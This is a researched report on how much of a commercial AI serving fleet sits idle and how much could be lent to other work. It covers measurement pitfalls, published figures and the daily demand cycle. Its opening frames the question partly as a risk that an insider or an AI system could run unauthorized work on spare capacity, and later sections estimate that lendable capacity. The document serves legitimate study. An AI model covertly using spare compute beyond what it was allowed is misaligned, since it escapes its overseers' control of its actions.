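# Utilization rates and spare capacity in commercial AI serving fleets

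## What does it mean for an AI serving fleet to be idle?

Companies that sell access to AI models run them on accelerators, chips (usually graphics processing units, or GPUs) that do the models' arithmetic at high speed. The accelerators a provider uses to answer customers' requests make up its serving fleet. At any moment, some of them have no work and others do less than they could. How much of a fleet is idle, and how much of that idle capacity could someone turn to other work before customers noticed? Providers care about these questions because they never recover the cost of an unused accelerator-hour, as Zhu (2026) points out in *Spot Markets for AI Inference*. People who study the risks of advanced AI care because a small share of a large fleet might be enough for an insider or an AI system to do a great deal of unauthorized work. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end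 of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, at fifty times human thinking speed, on 6% of its computing.

Neither question has an answer until it is clear what "idle" refers to, and the word covers several quite different conditions of a chip.

### The path of a request

When a customer sends a question to a chatbot, it arrives at the provider's gateway, and a router passes it to a replica, which is a copy of the model loaded on one or more accelerators. A small model may fit on a single accelerator, while a large one may need eight or more. The replica has to be ready before the question arrives because the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) often take up tens or hundreds of gigabytes and are slow to load. Starting a replica from nothing, including loading the weights, is called a cold start. *ModelLess* (Shi, Wu and colleagues,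 2026) reports a cold start of more than four minutes for one large model at the Chinese technology company Ant Group.

The replica then works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and stores the intermediate results in a key-value (KV) cache. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes a pass through the entire model, but the KV cache lets the replica avoid reprocessing the earlier text. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that arithmetic speed limits prefill and memory speed limits decode, so a chip leaves much of its arithmetic capacity unused during decode. Which phase takes longer depends on the request. With 128-token answers from a seven-billion-parameter model, decode took most of the time until prompts reached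 about 2,000 tokens, and prefill took most of it beyond that length.

Each decode step has to read the model's weights from memory, so it is more efficient to advance many answers with each read. This is called batching. In its usual form, continuous batching, requests can join or leave the batch at every step. Wang and colleagues found that as the batch grows, the replica's total output rises by smaller and smaller amounts, and each answer arrives more slowly. The memory left over for KV caches limits how large the batch can be.

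A replica has no fixed capacity. A provider that promises fast answers must keep its batches small, so the same hardware produces fewer tokens than it would if customers could wait longer. In Zhu's model, one extra token per second of interactive work (requests that need an answer within seconds) displaces more than one token per second of deferrable work, which can wait minutes or hours. The percentage of capacity a fleet is using therefore depends on an assumed response speed, which may not be stated.

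Providers measure speed with two numbers. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer, including any queueing and prefill. Time per output token is the average interval between later pieces. The values a provider promises or aims for are its latency target, which engineering papers call a service-level objective (SLO).

MLCommons (2026), the consortium behind the MLPerf speed benchmarks, sets two such targets for tests of gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. In the interactive test, the 99th-percentile time to first token may not exceed 2 seconds, and each further token may take up to 15 milliseconds. The limits in the looser "server" test are 3 seconds and 80 milliseconds. At these limits, an answer of average length in that benchmark (1,250 tokens) takes about 20 seconds in the interactive test and more than a minute and a half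 in the server test.

Shi and colleagues use a different kind of target for Ant Group's services, based on the median. Their stricter target is a median time to first token below 2 seconds on prompts of under 4,000 tokens, and their standard one is a median below 4 seconds. A median target allows half of all requests to exceed the limit by any amount, while a 99th-percentile target allows only one in a hundred to do so.

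### Utilization of what?

Utilization is the used share of a capacity, and people who quote a figure often leave out which capacity they mean.

The coarsest measure counts an accelerator as in use once the provider has assigned it to a service. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, a study of Google's own accelerators, call this occupancy and warn that it can be high while chips wait for data or run badly written code. Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, recorded 756 GPUs at a university every second for 31 days. In jobs that lasted two hours or more, the GPUs spent 24% of their assigned time with no program loaded. For another 15%, a program was loaded but did almost no computing, memory traffic or communication for at least five seconds at a stretch. The GPUs were active for the remaining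 61%. In one job, the loaded but inactive state drew around 110 watts, compared with roughly 35 after the program ended. A university's mix of experiments is no guide to the proportions in a commercial fleet, but the same three states exist in both.

NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* defines the figure most people know as "GPU utilization" as the percentage of the last sample period, at most one second long, in which one or more kernels (programs that run on the GPU) were executing. Unlike occupancy, this figure shows when a chip has no work, but it doesn't measure how much of the chip the work uses. Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) point out in *Plenty of Room in the Middle* that a job using just one of the 108 compute units, called streaming multiprocessors, on NVIDIA's A100 can register as 100% utilization. They checked this with a kernel that looped endlessly on a varying number of units.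 *I paid for the whole GPU* (2025), a guide by Modal, a company that rents out GPU capacity, describes a stranger case in which several GPUs deadlock while exchanging data. The exchange itself runs as a kernel, so all of them appear fully utilized while no work gets done.

NVIDIA's monitoring software offers a finer measure, the activity of the compute units. NVIDIA's *Profiling* documentation defines this as the fraction of time in which a unit had at least one group of threads active, averaged over all units. Threads waiting for memory count as active, so the value can be high while little computing happens. According to NVIDIA, a value of 80% or more is necessary but not sufficient for effective use, and a value below 50% probably indicates a problem. Because the measure is an average, a value of 20% can mean that a program occupies a fifth of the units all the time or every unit for a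 fifth of the time. The difference matters to anyone hoping to borrow the whole chip, which is free for four-fifths of the interval in the second case but never in the first.

Utilization readings also vary with the phase of inference, even when demand for the service doesn't change. Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, recorded a related counter on an H100, a later NVIDIA chip, while it served several open models. For the same calculation in the same model, with the same prompt length and batch size, the counter read about 97% when the prompt was new and about 9% when the KV cache already held nearly all of the prompt.

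Memory use is the easiest measure to take and perhaps the least informative about load. vLLM, a widely used program for running replicas, takes 90% of an accelerator's memory by default for weights, working data and KV cache, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. It does so before any request arrives. In a vLLM discussion thread, *Question regarding the nearly double GPU memory consumption*, a user asked why a small model filled about 23 gigabytes and was told that vLLM reserves the maximum possible space for the KV cache in advance. An idle replica can therefore show the same memory use as a busy one. The share of the reserved cache that holds live requests would be a better guide to load, but the usual memory reading does not show it.

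The most demanding measure compares the arithmetic that a chip performs with the most it could perform. When engineers calculate it from the structure of the model they call it model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, where FLOPs are elementary arithmetic operations. The calculation is easy to get wrong. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, describe a training job on 288 of NVIDIA's GPUs whose software reported 54%. Counters on the chips put it at 26%, because the software's formula did not fit the model's design. Their alternative needs only two hardware readings:

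share of peak arithmetic ≈ (share of cycles in which the matrix units are active) × (clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the matrix units are active in 40% of cycles and the clock runs at 90% of its maximum, the chip delivers roughly 36% of its peak. In controlled tests on two generations of chips, this estimate came within two percentage points of the true figure after a correction for padding. This measure is the closest to what the buyer of a chip paid for, and Pedersen and colleagues estimate that each percentage point recovered across a large fleet is worth millions of dollars. However, it doesn't show whether the rest of the peak was attainable. They consider 35% to 50% healthy even in training, which suits the hardware better than decode does.

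### One fleet, three figures

Suppose a provider owns 1,000 accelerators and has assigned 900 of them to services. On average, the assigned accelerators are running a program 70% of the time, and while running they perform arithmetic at 20% of their peak rate.

| Measure | Share of the row above | Equivalent accelerators | Share of the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned to a service | 90% of 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
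| Running a program | 70% of 900 | 630 | 63% |
| Peak arithmetic performed | 20% of 630 | 126 | 12.6% |

The fleet's utilization can correctly be given as 90%, 63% or 12.6%, depending on which row of the table is used. Published figures differ widely in part because they correspond to different rows. The percentages can be multiplied down the column only because each is a share of the previous row. Wongpanich and colleagues build Google's efficiency measure in the same way, from the share of fleet time in which a job has all the chips it needs, the share of that time in which it makes progress, and how close that progress comes to the ideal speed. A dashboard that covers only assigned chips would show 70% for this fleet instead of the table's 63%, and a reader who did not know about the 100 unassigned chips could not tell that they had been left out.

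### Idle capacity and lendable capacity

Subtracting 126 from 1,000 leaves 874 accelerators, which consist of 100 unassigned chips, an average of 270 assigned chips with nothing running, and 504 chips' worth of arithmetic that busy chips did not perform. Not all of this is lendable capacity, which is the part that other work could use while the provider still meets its latency targets. The lendable part has to be worked out separately for each of the three categories.

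Unassigned chips are the simple case. Each one is entirely unused, and the only question is whether the operator is holding it back for a reason, such as to replace chips that fail.

The 270 are harder because they are the sum of many gaps between requests, on different chips at different times, rather than 270 particular machines. Shi and colleagues describe how another workload, the borrower, can use such a gap on chips held by a service, the owner. Once the owner has gone a set time without a request, say a minute, its replica goes to sleep and the borrower's model loads. When the owner's next request arrives, the customer waits while the borrower leaves and the owner's replica returns. The usable time in a gap is therefore its length minus the borrower's loading and leaving times. If leaving takes 3 seconds, a 62-second gap gives 54 seconds of use when loading takes 5 seconds, but only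 29 when loading takes 30. Shi and colleagues call idle time reclaimable capacity if the owner's replica can sleep through it and the service still meets its latency target. Their net reclaimable capacity is what remains after they subtract the borrower's loading and leaving times and discard gaps too short to be useful.

How much idle time can be lent out depends on the pattern of requests at least as much as on the amount of idle time. Suppose two services each have 20 seconds of work every ten minutes, but one receives a single request and the other receives 200 spread over the 20 seconds. Suppose also that both sleep between these periods and take 5 seconds to wake. Every customer of the first service waits at least 5 seconds for a first token, so the service misses a 2-second median target. At the second service, the delay falls mainly on the fifty or so requests that arrive while the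 replica is waking. That service can still meet the median target, but it would miss a 2-second target at the 99th percentile. Whether a gap can be lent out therefore depends on the latency target as well as the request pattern, and can't be determined from a utilization percentage.

The remaining 504 is the largest part of the total and the easiest to misread. It is unused arithmetic on busy chips, and a second program could use it only if it also had memory, most of which the first program has already taken. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a 373-gigabyte model is placed alongside another on eight cards of 141 gigabytes each. It takes about 47 gigabytes per card, a third of the memory, from the space that the first model uses for its KV cache. Automatic scaling cannot free only the empty part of the cache, because it removes whole replicas, according to *MOLT* (2026), which presents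 a system for fine-tuning models in the spare memory of serving GPUs. In decode, the connection to memory is often the busiest part of the chip, so a second program that also reads a lot of data slows the first.

Sheinberg and colleagues are more hopeful about sharing, with good reason for the university cluster they studied in 2024. More than 70% of jobs there used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory, so a second job would often have fitted next to the first. A serving replica that reserves 90% of the memory from the start leaves no such room unless the operator configures it differently.

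Some of the apparent slack is an artifact of the hardware. Siavashi and colleagues found that the H100 pads the matrices in decode to blocks of 64 rows, so a batch of 32 requests fills half of each block and a batch of one fills a single row. They describe the gap between the counter and the useful work as "not recoverable headroom", because retuning the software can't remove the empty rows, though more tokens in each step would fill them.

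The easiest borrower to fit onto a busy chip is therefore one who wants the model already loaded there. The borrower's requests can join the batch, share the weights the chip is already reading, and use arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused, until the cache fills or the other answers slow down past their target. Zhu notes that dividing a replica between interactive and deferrable work takes only a scheduler setting, whereas moving accelerators to a different model requires loading new weights, which takes seconds or minutes. A borrower who wants extra answers from the provider's own model can draw on some of the 504, while one who wants to train a model or run a different one depends mostly on the other 370.

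## Why do published utilization figures range from 5% to 75%?

Published utilization figures for AI hardware vary mostly because people use "utilization" for several different measures, and because some fleets belong to companies with little traffic while others pool the requests of many customers. The lowest well-known figure is 5%, from a study of companies that rent GPUs in the cloud. Ant Group's serving fleet is at the high end, at 75% by day and 61% by night.

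### Companies that run their own GPUs

The 5% figure comes from Cast AI's *Kubernetes Optimization Report* (2026). Kubernetes is software that runs programs across groups of machines, called clusters. Cast AI, which sells tools that make these clusters cheaper to run, measured tens of thousands of them on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, with GPU readings up to April 2026. TechNewsWorld's *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle* (2026) reports 23,000 clusters.

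Cast AI measured each cluster before its owner switched on Cast AI's automation, so the sample probably includes few companies that already ran their GPUs well. In the report's press release, co-founder Laurent Gil calls autonomous optimization, which the company sells, "the only rational response" to rising GPU prices. The readings are still direct measurements. The same clusters used only 8% of their ordinary processors, which suggests that the habits behind the 5% are not specific to AI.

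The report uses "utilization" in more than one sense, though. In one example, a customer with roughly 100 GPUs turned on automated sharing, and its "GPU utilization" rose from a steady 100% to between 200% and 300%. A chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time, so the figure only makes sense as the number of GPUs that programs have requested for each GPU the customer pays for. By that measure, any company that gives each program its own GPU scores 100%, even if the programs do almost nothing.

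A utilization figure also depends on whether it averages over clusters or over GPUs. Cast AI describes the 5% as both an average "across the clusters" and a "fleet-wide" average, but the two can differ widely. Suppose 99 clusters each have four GPUs at 4% utilization, and one cluster has 1,000 GPUs at 50%. The average is then about 4.5% across clusters and 37% across GPUs.

The best cluster in the study, which had 136 NVIDIA H200 chips, sustained 49% utilization, so the hardware can run well above 5%. Gil attributes the low average to hoarding, because new GPUs take a long time to arrive and a company that gives some up may not get them back. Utilization also swings widely within the day, which Cast AI takes as a sign that companies buy enough GPUs for their peak demand.

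VentureBeat, a technology news outlet with a research arm, surveyed people instead of reading hardware counters. Its *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) covers 102 respondents in September, all of whom worked for or consulted to organizations with at least 100 employees. Among those running AI in production, 81% said that the GPUs they use sit idle at least half the time, compared with 80% in August. *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives VentureBeat's pooled result for July to September as 79% of 385 respondents, with monthly values between 77% and 81%. With around a hundred answers a month, chance alone could move such a share by seven or eight points either way, so the monthly changes are not evidence of a trend.

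The 79% is a share of respondents, not GPUs, and is compatible with a wide range of GPU utilization. If 79% of companies use their GPUs between none and half of the time, and the other 21% use theirs between half and all of the time, the average company's figure could be anywhere from about 10% to 60%. 机器之心 adds ambiguity by equating "idle half the time" with "average utilization of 50% or less", because the second phrase could also refer to how much arithmetic the GPUs perform.

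Respondents may also misjudge their own utilization. The Uptime Institute (2025), a research firm for the data-center industry, reports that many AI teams do not know their actual GPU utilization and often assume it is higher than it is. If VentureBeat's respondents make the same mistake, 79% is an underestimate. VentureBeat has less at stake than Cast AI, although a news outlet also gains from a striking number.

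Some companies leave expensive GPUs idle even while AI providers complain of shortages. According to 机器之心, many bought GPUs during the shortage for fear of missing out, then lacked the projects and engineers to keep them busy. Their staff preferred the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which a company can't install on its own GPUs. Of the companies with mostly idle GPUs, 70% still plan to add, expand or replace a computing platform within a year. Among those planning a purchase, 90% are looking at public clouds and model providers and 8% at private clusters. Some of the idle GPUs may be a deliberate reserve, and some of the new platforms may replace old ones. But if this account is broadly right, work that might have filled these companies' GPUs goes to the providers' fleets instead, so low utilization among customers is no reason to expect low utilization among providers.

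### One cluster, several percentages

Correct utilization figures for the same GPUs can differ widely, depending on what is measured and whether the figure is a mean or a median. Lin, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *FlexPipe*, analyzed two weeks of GPU use at Alibaba, the Chinese cloud company. One of its clusters, with 468 GPUs, ran only inference, meaning that it answered requests to finished models. Programs there filled an average of 43% of the GPU memory, with a median of 29%. Average utilization of the compute units was 17%, with a median of 9%. They also found that services had subscribed to Alibaba's GPUs at an average rate of 216%, or about two services to each GPU.

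The averages exceed the medians because a minority of the GPUs were nearly full. At the 95th percentile, memory use was 99% and compute-unit utilization was 81%. On average, 57% of memory was free, but it was fragmented because different models had taken parts of the memory across the cluster. The chance of getting a GPU with more than 85% of its memory free was 8.7%, and the chance of getting four on the same server was 0.02%.

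This cluster is probably a poor guide to a fleet that serves the largest models. It had 468 GPUs in 430 servers, so nearly every server held just one, while a large model may need eight that exchange data at high speed. A vLLM replica on default settings would also use around 90% of GPU memory, so the median of 29% suggests that most of these GPUs were running something smaller.

Lin and colleagues have a stake in the result too, since they measured the waste to motivate a system that reduces it. But Alibaba has put the request traces and GPU data online, where anyone can check them.

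Memory figures allow a comparison of different fleets on the same measure. In *Harvest*, Gopal and Kaffes (2026) collected figures from several clusters to support their system, which borrows unused GPU memory. In a 2020 Alibaba cluster of about 6,500 GPUs, which mixed training with inference, about 68% of machines used no more than a fifth of their GPU memory. At ByteDance, memory use was 42%, and 48% after the company let programs share GPUs. In Kalos, a cluster for developing large language models, half of the GPUs had more than 75% of their memory filled. So even on the same measure, a typical machine's memory use can be below 20% or above 75%, depending on what the cluster is for.

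### The 11% at xAI

In the spring of 2026, several outlets reported that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was using only about a tenth of its GPUs. The number came from an internal memo. Nicolls wrote in the memo that the training performance of xAI's compute was "embarrassingly low", according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* (2026). The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* (2026), citing a person who saw the data in the memo, reports that model FLOPs utilization had been around 11% in recent weeks. This figure is the arithmetic performed as a share of the theoretical maximum, and both outlets discuss it in connection with training.

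A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40% on this measure, and called xAI's 11% appallingly low. The realistic standard for good engineering is therefore roughly 40% rather than 100%, and xAI's figure is about a quarter of that.

The memo's figure is compatible with every GPU running around the clock at 11% of its peak speed. Mujtaba's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* instead presents it as the share of chips in use, which implies that nearly 490,000 were idle. Mujtaba contrasts the 11% with 43–46% for Meta and Google, but those values are so close to the usual results for well-run training that they very likely also describe arithmetic speed relative to peak, not the share of chips in use.

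The Uptime Institute gives both kinds of figure for GPU servers used in training. The servers operate about 80% of the time, and while they run, even well-optimized models reach only 35% to 45% of the chips' computing performance. Multiplying the two gives 28% to 36%, so one article could report a well-run training fleet at 80% utilization and another could report the same fleet at about 30%.

These sources disagree about whether serving achieves higher or lower utilization than training. The Information considers low utilization less of a problem in inference, because developers can run finished models more predictably. The Uptime Institute expects inference to be worse, because the work rises and falls with the number and complexity of requests. Part of the disagreement may again come from differences in what is measured. Decode uses so little arithmetic capacity that a serving fleet could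 easily be busy for more hours than a training fleet while using a smaller share of its arithmetic capacity.

### What pooling changes

A company with little traffic will have low utilization if it uses its own replica. Suppose its staff send 200 questions a day, and each takes 20 seconds to answer. The replica works for at most 4,000 of the day's 86,400 seconds, which is just under 5%. The company can't buy only part of a replica, and if it shut the replica down between questions, its staff would have to wait through a cold start. A provider with twenty such customers for the same model could serve them all from one replica, using batching to answer overlapping questions at the same time.

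Larger companies gain from pooling because their ups and downs partly cancel. Say that each company's demand averages *m* accelerators with a standard deviation of *s*, that demands are independent, and that whoever runs the hardware keeps three standard deviations above the average. When *N* companies share a fleet, the average share of accelerators in use is

utilization = *m* ÷ (*m* + 3*s* ÷ √*N*)

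With *m* = 1 and *s* = 2, a company on its own reaches 14% utilization, and a pool of 100 companies reaches about 63%. Real pools gain less because many customers work the same hours, so their demand is not independent.

Cast AI reports that ALLEN Digital, an online education company, ran seven models on GPU machines that were always on but received only intermittent requests. Putting the models on shared GPUs cut its costs by 30–40%, and moving to smaller machines brought the saving to more than 70% compared with its previous service. This is a vendor's account of its own customer, but the mechanism is plausible, and Cast AI found almost no GPU sharing elsewhere in its sample.

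Sharing GPUs did not lead to high utilization at Alibaba. About two services shared each GPU, and the median GPU in the inference cluster still used only 9% of its compute units. Lin and colleagues describe a mix of many models, each with its own requests. Two lightly used models on one GPU can't share a batch, and each needs its own weights in memory. Large providers have an advantage because many of their customers use the same few models.

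Even a very large owner can have too little traffic to keep its machines busy. Colossus 1, an xAI data center that grew to more than 220,000 accelerators, switched to serving Anthropic's models. Tom's Hardware cites reports that it may have had more capacity than users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, needed. If so, Anthropic's customers are using much of the hardware that xAI's customers did not need.

| Source and figure | Measure | Type of fleet | What one may infer |
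|---|---|---|---|
| Cast AI: 5% | "GPU utilization", average | Companies' rented clusters before optimization | Companies with their own GPUs often leave them idle; little about providers |
| Cast AI: 49% | The same | One cluster of 136 H200s | The low average is not a hardware limit |
| VentureBeat's pooled surveys, as given by 机器之心: 79% of respondents | Belief that GPUs are idle at least half the time | Organizations with 100 or more employees | Average use per company anywhere from about 10% to 60% |
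| Lin and colleagues: mean 43%, median 29% | Memory filled | Alibaba inference cluster with many models | Much free memory, in scattered pieces |
| Lin and colleagues: mean 17%, median 9% | Compute-unit utilization | The same cluster | Far less computing than memory use would suggest |
| Gopal and Kaffes: half of GPUs above 75% | Memory filled | Cluster for developing language models | Little room for a second large program on many GPUs |
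| Uptime Institute: 80% | Time in operation | Training servers | About a fifth of the time lost |
| Uptime Institute: 35–45% | Arithmetic performed while running | Well-optimized training | A realistic standard for training |
| The Information: 11% | Arithmetic performed | xAI, in training | Inefficient training; no count of idle GPUs |

### What the large providers disclose

For the largest Western developers, the percentages above concern training or come from outsiders. xAI's figure became public through a leak. Google's researchers have published the method behind the company's own efficiency measure, but the method doesn't show the load on Google's chatbot. Outsiders can tell from the Colossus 1 deal roughly how many accelerators Anthropic has gained, but not how busy it keeps them.

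Alibaba and Ant Group provide the closest thing to direct evidence about commercial serving. Applying their percentages to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google assumes a similar mix of models, similar chips and a similar daily pattern of customer demand, which is clearly wrong for the Alibaba cluster with single-GPU servers. To measure utilization at those three companies, an outsider would need hourly data from only the accelerators used for serving, showing how many the provider has assigned to each model, how much of the time they are processing at least one request, and how close their batches come to the largest size that the latency target allows.

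## How much capacity does the daily cycle of demand leave idle?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish hourly data of that kind, but part of a fleet's idle capacity can be estimated from how customer demand varies over a day. People send most of their requests during working hours. A provider that wants to answer quickly at the busiest hour needs enough accelerators for that hour, which is more than it needs to serve customers at four in the morning.

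### The basic calculation

Suppose a provider has exactly enough accelerators for its peak and uses them for nothing else. Then

average utilization = mean load ÷ peak load

In practice, providers also hold headroom, which is capacity above the expected peak for bursts, forecast errors and failures. If headroom makes the fleet larger by a fraction *m*,

average utilization = mean load ÷ (peak load × (1 + *m*))

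Capacity here means the work a fleet can do within its latency target, so a fleet running at 100% of capacity may still use only a fraction of its peak arithmetic throughput.

Zhu uses 30 days of hourly data from Qubax, an online market for AI inference. On the average day, the busiest hour had 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. A fleet sized for that peak would run at 69% of capacity on average, or 63% with 10% headroom.

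Most of the idle capacity comes at night. A smooth wave with the same peak and trough as the real demand curve also averages 69% of its peak, so it is a reasonable approximation. If demand followed that wave, a fleet of 1,000 accelerators without headroom would have none free at the peak, about 615 free at the quietest moment, and about 460 free for eight hours in a row. That nightly block is more useful to a borrower than the same amount of time in short gaps between requests, because the borrower's model has to load only once.

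Zhu's 69% is probably too high for a real provider, because averaging 30 days smooths out the busiest ones. If the worst day's peak is 15% above the average day's, a fleet sized for that peak would average 60% utilization. Qubax is also a secondary market, where people resell inference capacity well below list price, and its buyers may be active at different times from a chatbot's users.

Data from Microsoft's cloud, Azure, show a sharper peak. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) plotted 24 hours of the data minute by minute, and the busiest minute had 1.7 times the average load. A fleet sized for that minute would run at about 59% of capacity on average. The data come from *DynamoLLM* (Stojkovic, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tracked two Azure services for a week, one for conversation and one for coding. Conversation peaked at 1.7 times its weekly average and 3.3 times its lowest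 level. Coding peaked at 2.8 times its average and 34.6 times its lowest level, with little activity at weekends.

| Demand | Peak ÷ mean | Average utilization, no headroom | With 10% headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu: marketplace, average day | 1.45 | 69% | 63% |
| Stojkovic and colleagues: conversation, one week | 1.7 | 59% | 53% |
| Stojkovic and colleagues: coding, one week | 2.8 | 36% | 32% |

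The peak-to-trough ratio is a poor guide to average utilization. Coding demand at its peak is 34.6 times its trough, and a smooth wave with that ratio would still average 51% of its peak. Coding demand averages only 36% because it spends far more of the week near the bottom of its range than near the top.

All of these percentages were calculated from demand rather than measured on the fleets themselves. The Azure records contain only the time of each request and its input and output token counts (Ye, Zhang and Tang, 2025). They are also from 2024, and the mix of requests can change quickly. *AGFT*, the same paper, reports that requests with long inputs and short answers rose from 46% of Azure's total in 2023 to 92% a year later.

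The calculation also assumes that the provider keeps the whole fleet ready to serve around the clock. Stojkovic and colleagues report that operators usually did so, because starting a new eight-GPU server took six to eight minutes. That is too slow for a sudden burst, and *DualScale* (2026) finds that demand in the Azure data swings even more from second to second than from hour to hour. But a provider can start servers ahead of a rise that comes every morning, so it could release part of its fleet each evening if it had another use for the chips.

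### Chat, code and general use at Alibaba

The daily cycle also depends on what customers use a model for. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud service, which uses on the order of 10,000 GPUs in dozens of regions and zones. Demand generally peaked in the afternoon and fell steeply in the early morning. The swing was most extreme for a code-completion model, in line with the Azure data, but *ServeGen* shows it only in a graph and gives no ratio.

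A role-playing chat model received requests at fairly regular intervals all day. Regular spacing from one moment to the next is compatible with a large difference in volume between day and night. The largest general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday and calmer on Thursday and Friday. Xiang and colleagues suspect that the regular pattern comes from people chatting and the bursts from companies submitting batches of requests through software. Requests to two reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, also rose and fell over the day but were not very bursty.

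A few customers can shape the daily demand curve. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 customers sent 90% of the requests, so the pool behaved more like one with a few dozen customers than one with thousands. Such a pool loses much of the benefit of pooling, and its demand curve can change whenever one large customer reschedules its work. Demand for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, was less concentrated, with the top 10 of nearly 26,000 customers sending half of the requests.

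Request counts are also an imperfect measure of load. Between midnight and afternoon, the average prompt to Alibaba's mid-sized model grew by 13% and the average answer shrank by 18%. If requests doubled, prompt tokens would rise by 126% but answer tokens by only 64%, so the daily cycle would be shallower for decode than for prefill.

### Ant Group's nights

*Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both demand and GPUs for an Ant Group platform for AI agents, which are programs that let a model work through a task in many steps using tools. The platform handles coding, testing, data analysis, office work and automated operations. It runs open-weight models such as GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with more than 1,000 replicas on over 10,000 GPUs. The study covers two weeks and a sample of 11.69 million requests from 1.42 million tasks.

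On weekday nights, requests fell to 17.6% of their daytime level, but GPU utilization fell only from 74.8% to 61.4%. A proportional drop would have taken it to about 13%. Power stayed at 80.0%, which seems to mean 80.0% of the daytime level, although the accompanying graph shows power relative to its two-week peak.

GPU utilization per request was therefore about 4.7 times as high at night as during the day. A straight line through the two points would put utilization at 58% or 59% with no requests. Zheng and colleagues do not explain the gap, so its possible causes can only be inferred, although some of their other findings help narrow them down.

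The way GPUs report utilization could account for much of it. Zheng and colleagues do not define their measure, but if it is NVIDIA's standard one, a GPU counts as equally busy whether the batch holds one request or fifty. A replica that averages 20 requests in progress by day would average 3.5 at 17.6% of that load. If requests arrive independently, it would still have at least one in progress about 97% of the time, so its utilization would barely change overnight. This applies only to replicas with many requests in progress by day. The utilization of a replica that averages 1.4 by day would fall from about 75% to 22%. Ant Group's figures would fit a fleet in which some models get enough traffic to keep their GPUs running all night and others get little at any hour.

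Other work may also be running on the same GPUs. The request counts come from a sample of the agent platform's traffic, while the GPU readings cover the whole cluster. Jobs outside the sample, such as evaluations, bulk processing or another department's service, would raise utilization without raising the request counts. Running other work at night is an established practice. DeepSeek, for example, has moved part of its serving fleet to research and training at night. Ant Group could also have taken replicas out of service in the evening. If the utilization measure covers only GPUs assigned to a model, a smaller night fleet would show high utilization with far fewer requests.

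A third possibility is that requests at night need more computation. They may go to models that use more GPUs per request. In the study, Kimi K2.7 Code and GLM 5.1 each received about 9% of requests, but GLM 5.1 typically occupied 13 times as many GPUs. Requests may also find less of their context in the cache at night. The median request had about 70,000 tokens of input, 98.1% of it already cached, so a similar request with nothing cached needs roughly fifty times as much prefill. Fewer cache hits are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because decode took 76% of request time in the sessions that produced most of the work. If that time is a fair guide to GPU use, prefill per request would have to grow about sixteenfold at night to account for the difference.

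Tasks that start automatically have the opposite effect. They make up a larger share of the work at night, and their prompts and answers are shorter. The typical prompt has 27,400 tokens, compared with 52,000 in tasks that users start. More automatic work should therefore reduce the compute needed for the average request at night.

Ant Group's power reading fits the idea that its GPUs run smaller batches at night. In an experiment by Ye and colleagues, five times as many simultaneous requests raised a GPU's average power only from 193 to 241 watts. Cutting the load to a fifth would therefore lower power to about 80% of the higher level. This matches Ant Group's figure, though partly by luck, since the hardware and models differ. Power is much more sensitive to load when a GPU is nearly empty. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) presents measurements of an H100 that received one request every four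 seconds. The GPU's power rose and fell as individual requests arrived and finished. If most of Ant Group's GPUs had been that empty at night, power would probably have fallen further.

How much capacity could be lent depends heavily on which explanation is right. If the GPUs run the usual models with small batches at night, a borrower who wants those models could add a great deal of work, even though the GPUs already appear to be 61% utilized. If other jobs are running at night, much of that capacity is already taken. Data on batch sizes or tokens produced per hour would help distinguish the two, but Zheng and colleagues publish neither by time of day.

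### What flattens the cycle

Tasks that start automatically are one source of demand at night. At Ant Group, they make up 35.8% of all tasks and are spread more evenly over the day than the tasks users start. Much of this work repeats at short intervals. Among recurring tasks, 88.3% belong to groups that typically run again within 30 minutes, as a program that checks a system for faults around the clock might.

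Constant work raises average utilization because it adds as much to the mean as to the peak. If a third of the average load is constant and the rest peaks at 1.7 times its own mean, the combined peak is 1.47 times the mean. A fleet sized for that peak averages 68% utilization instead of 59%. Ant Group's automatic tasks probably raise utilization by less, since they are smaller than the others. If automatic requests arrived at a constant rate, they could make up no more than 17.6% of daytime requests, because otherwise the total could not fall as low as it does at night.

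On other agent products, people start most sessions. *AgentLogs* (2026) covers sessions of GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, a coding assistant that runs on GitHub's servers. Failed automated workflows triggered 1.9% of sessions, security and quality alerts 0.3%, and other causes such as schedules 0.1%. Another 10.8% came through GitHub's API, Copilot chat or connected services such as Slack, and some of those may have been automatic. The rest mostly began when a developer wrote a comment, assigned an issue or typed a prompt.

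Agents at Ant Group seem rarely to work through the night on tasks people give them in the evening. The median user-started task lasted 21 seconds, and 99% finished within 25 minutes. Use of Alibaba's coding agent also follows office hours. *SMetric* (2026), which draws on two clusters with thousands of accelerators each, reports that usage peaks from 10 a.m. to noon. The spread of agents is therefore not enough to flatten demand while people still start most tasks, though longer tasks and more tasks that start automatically would change that.

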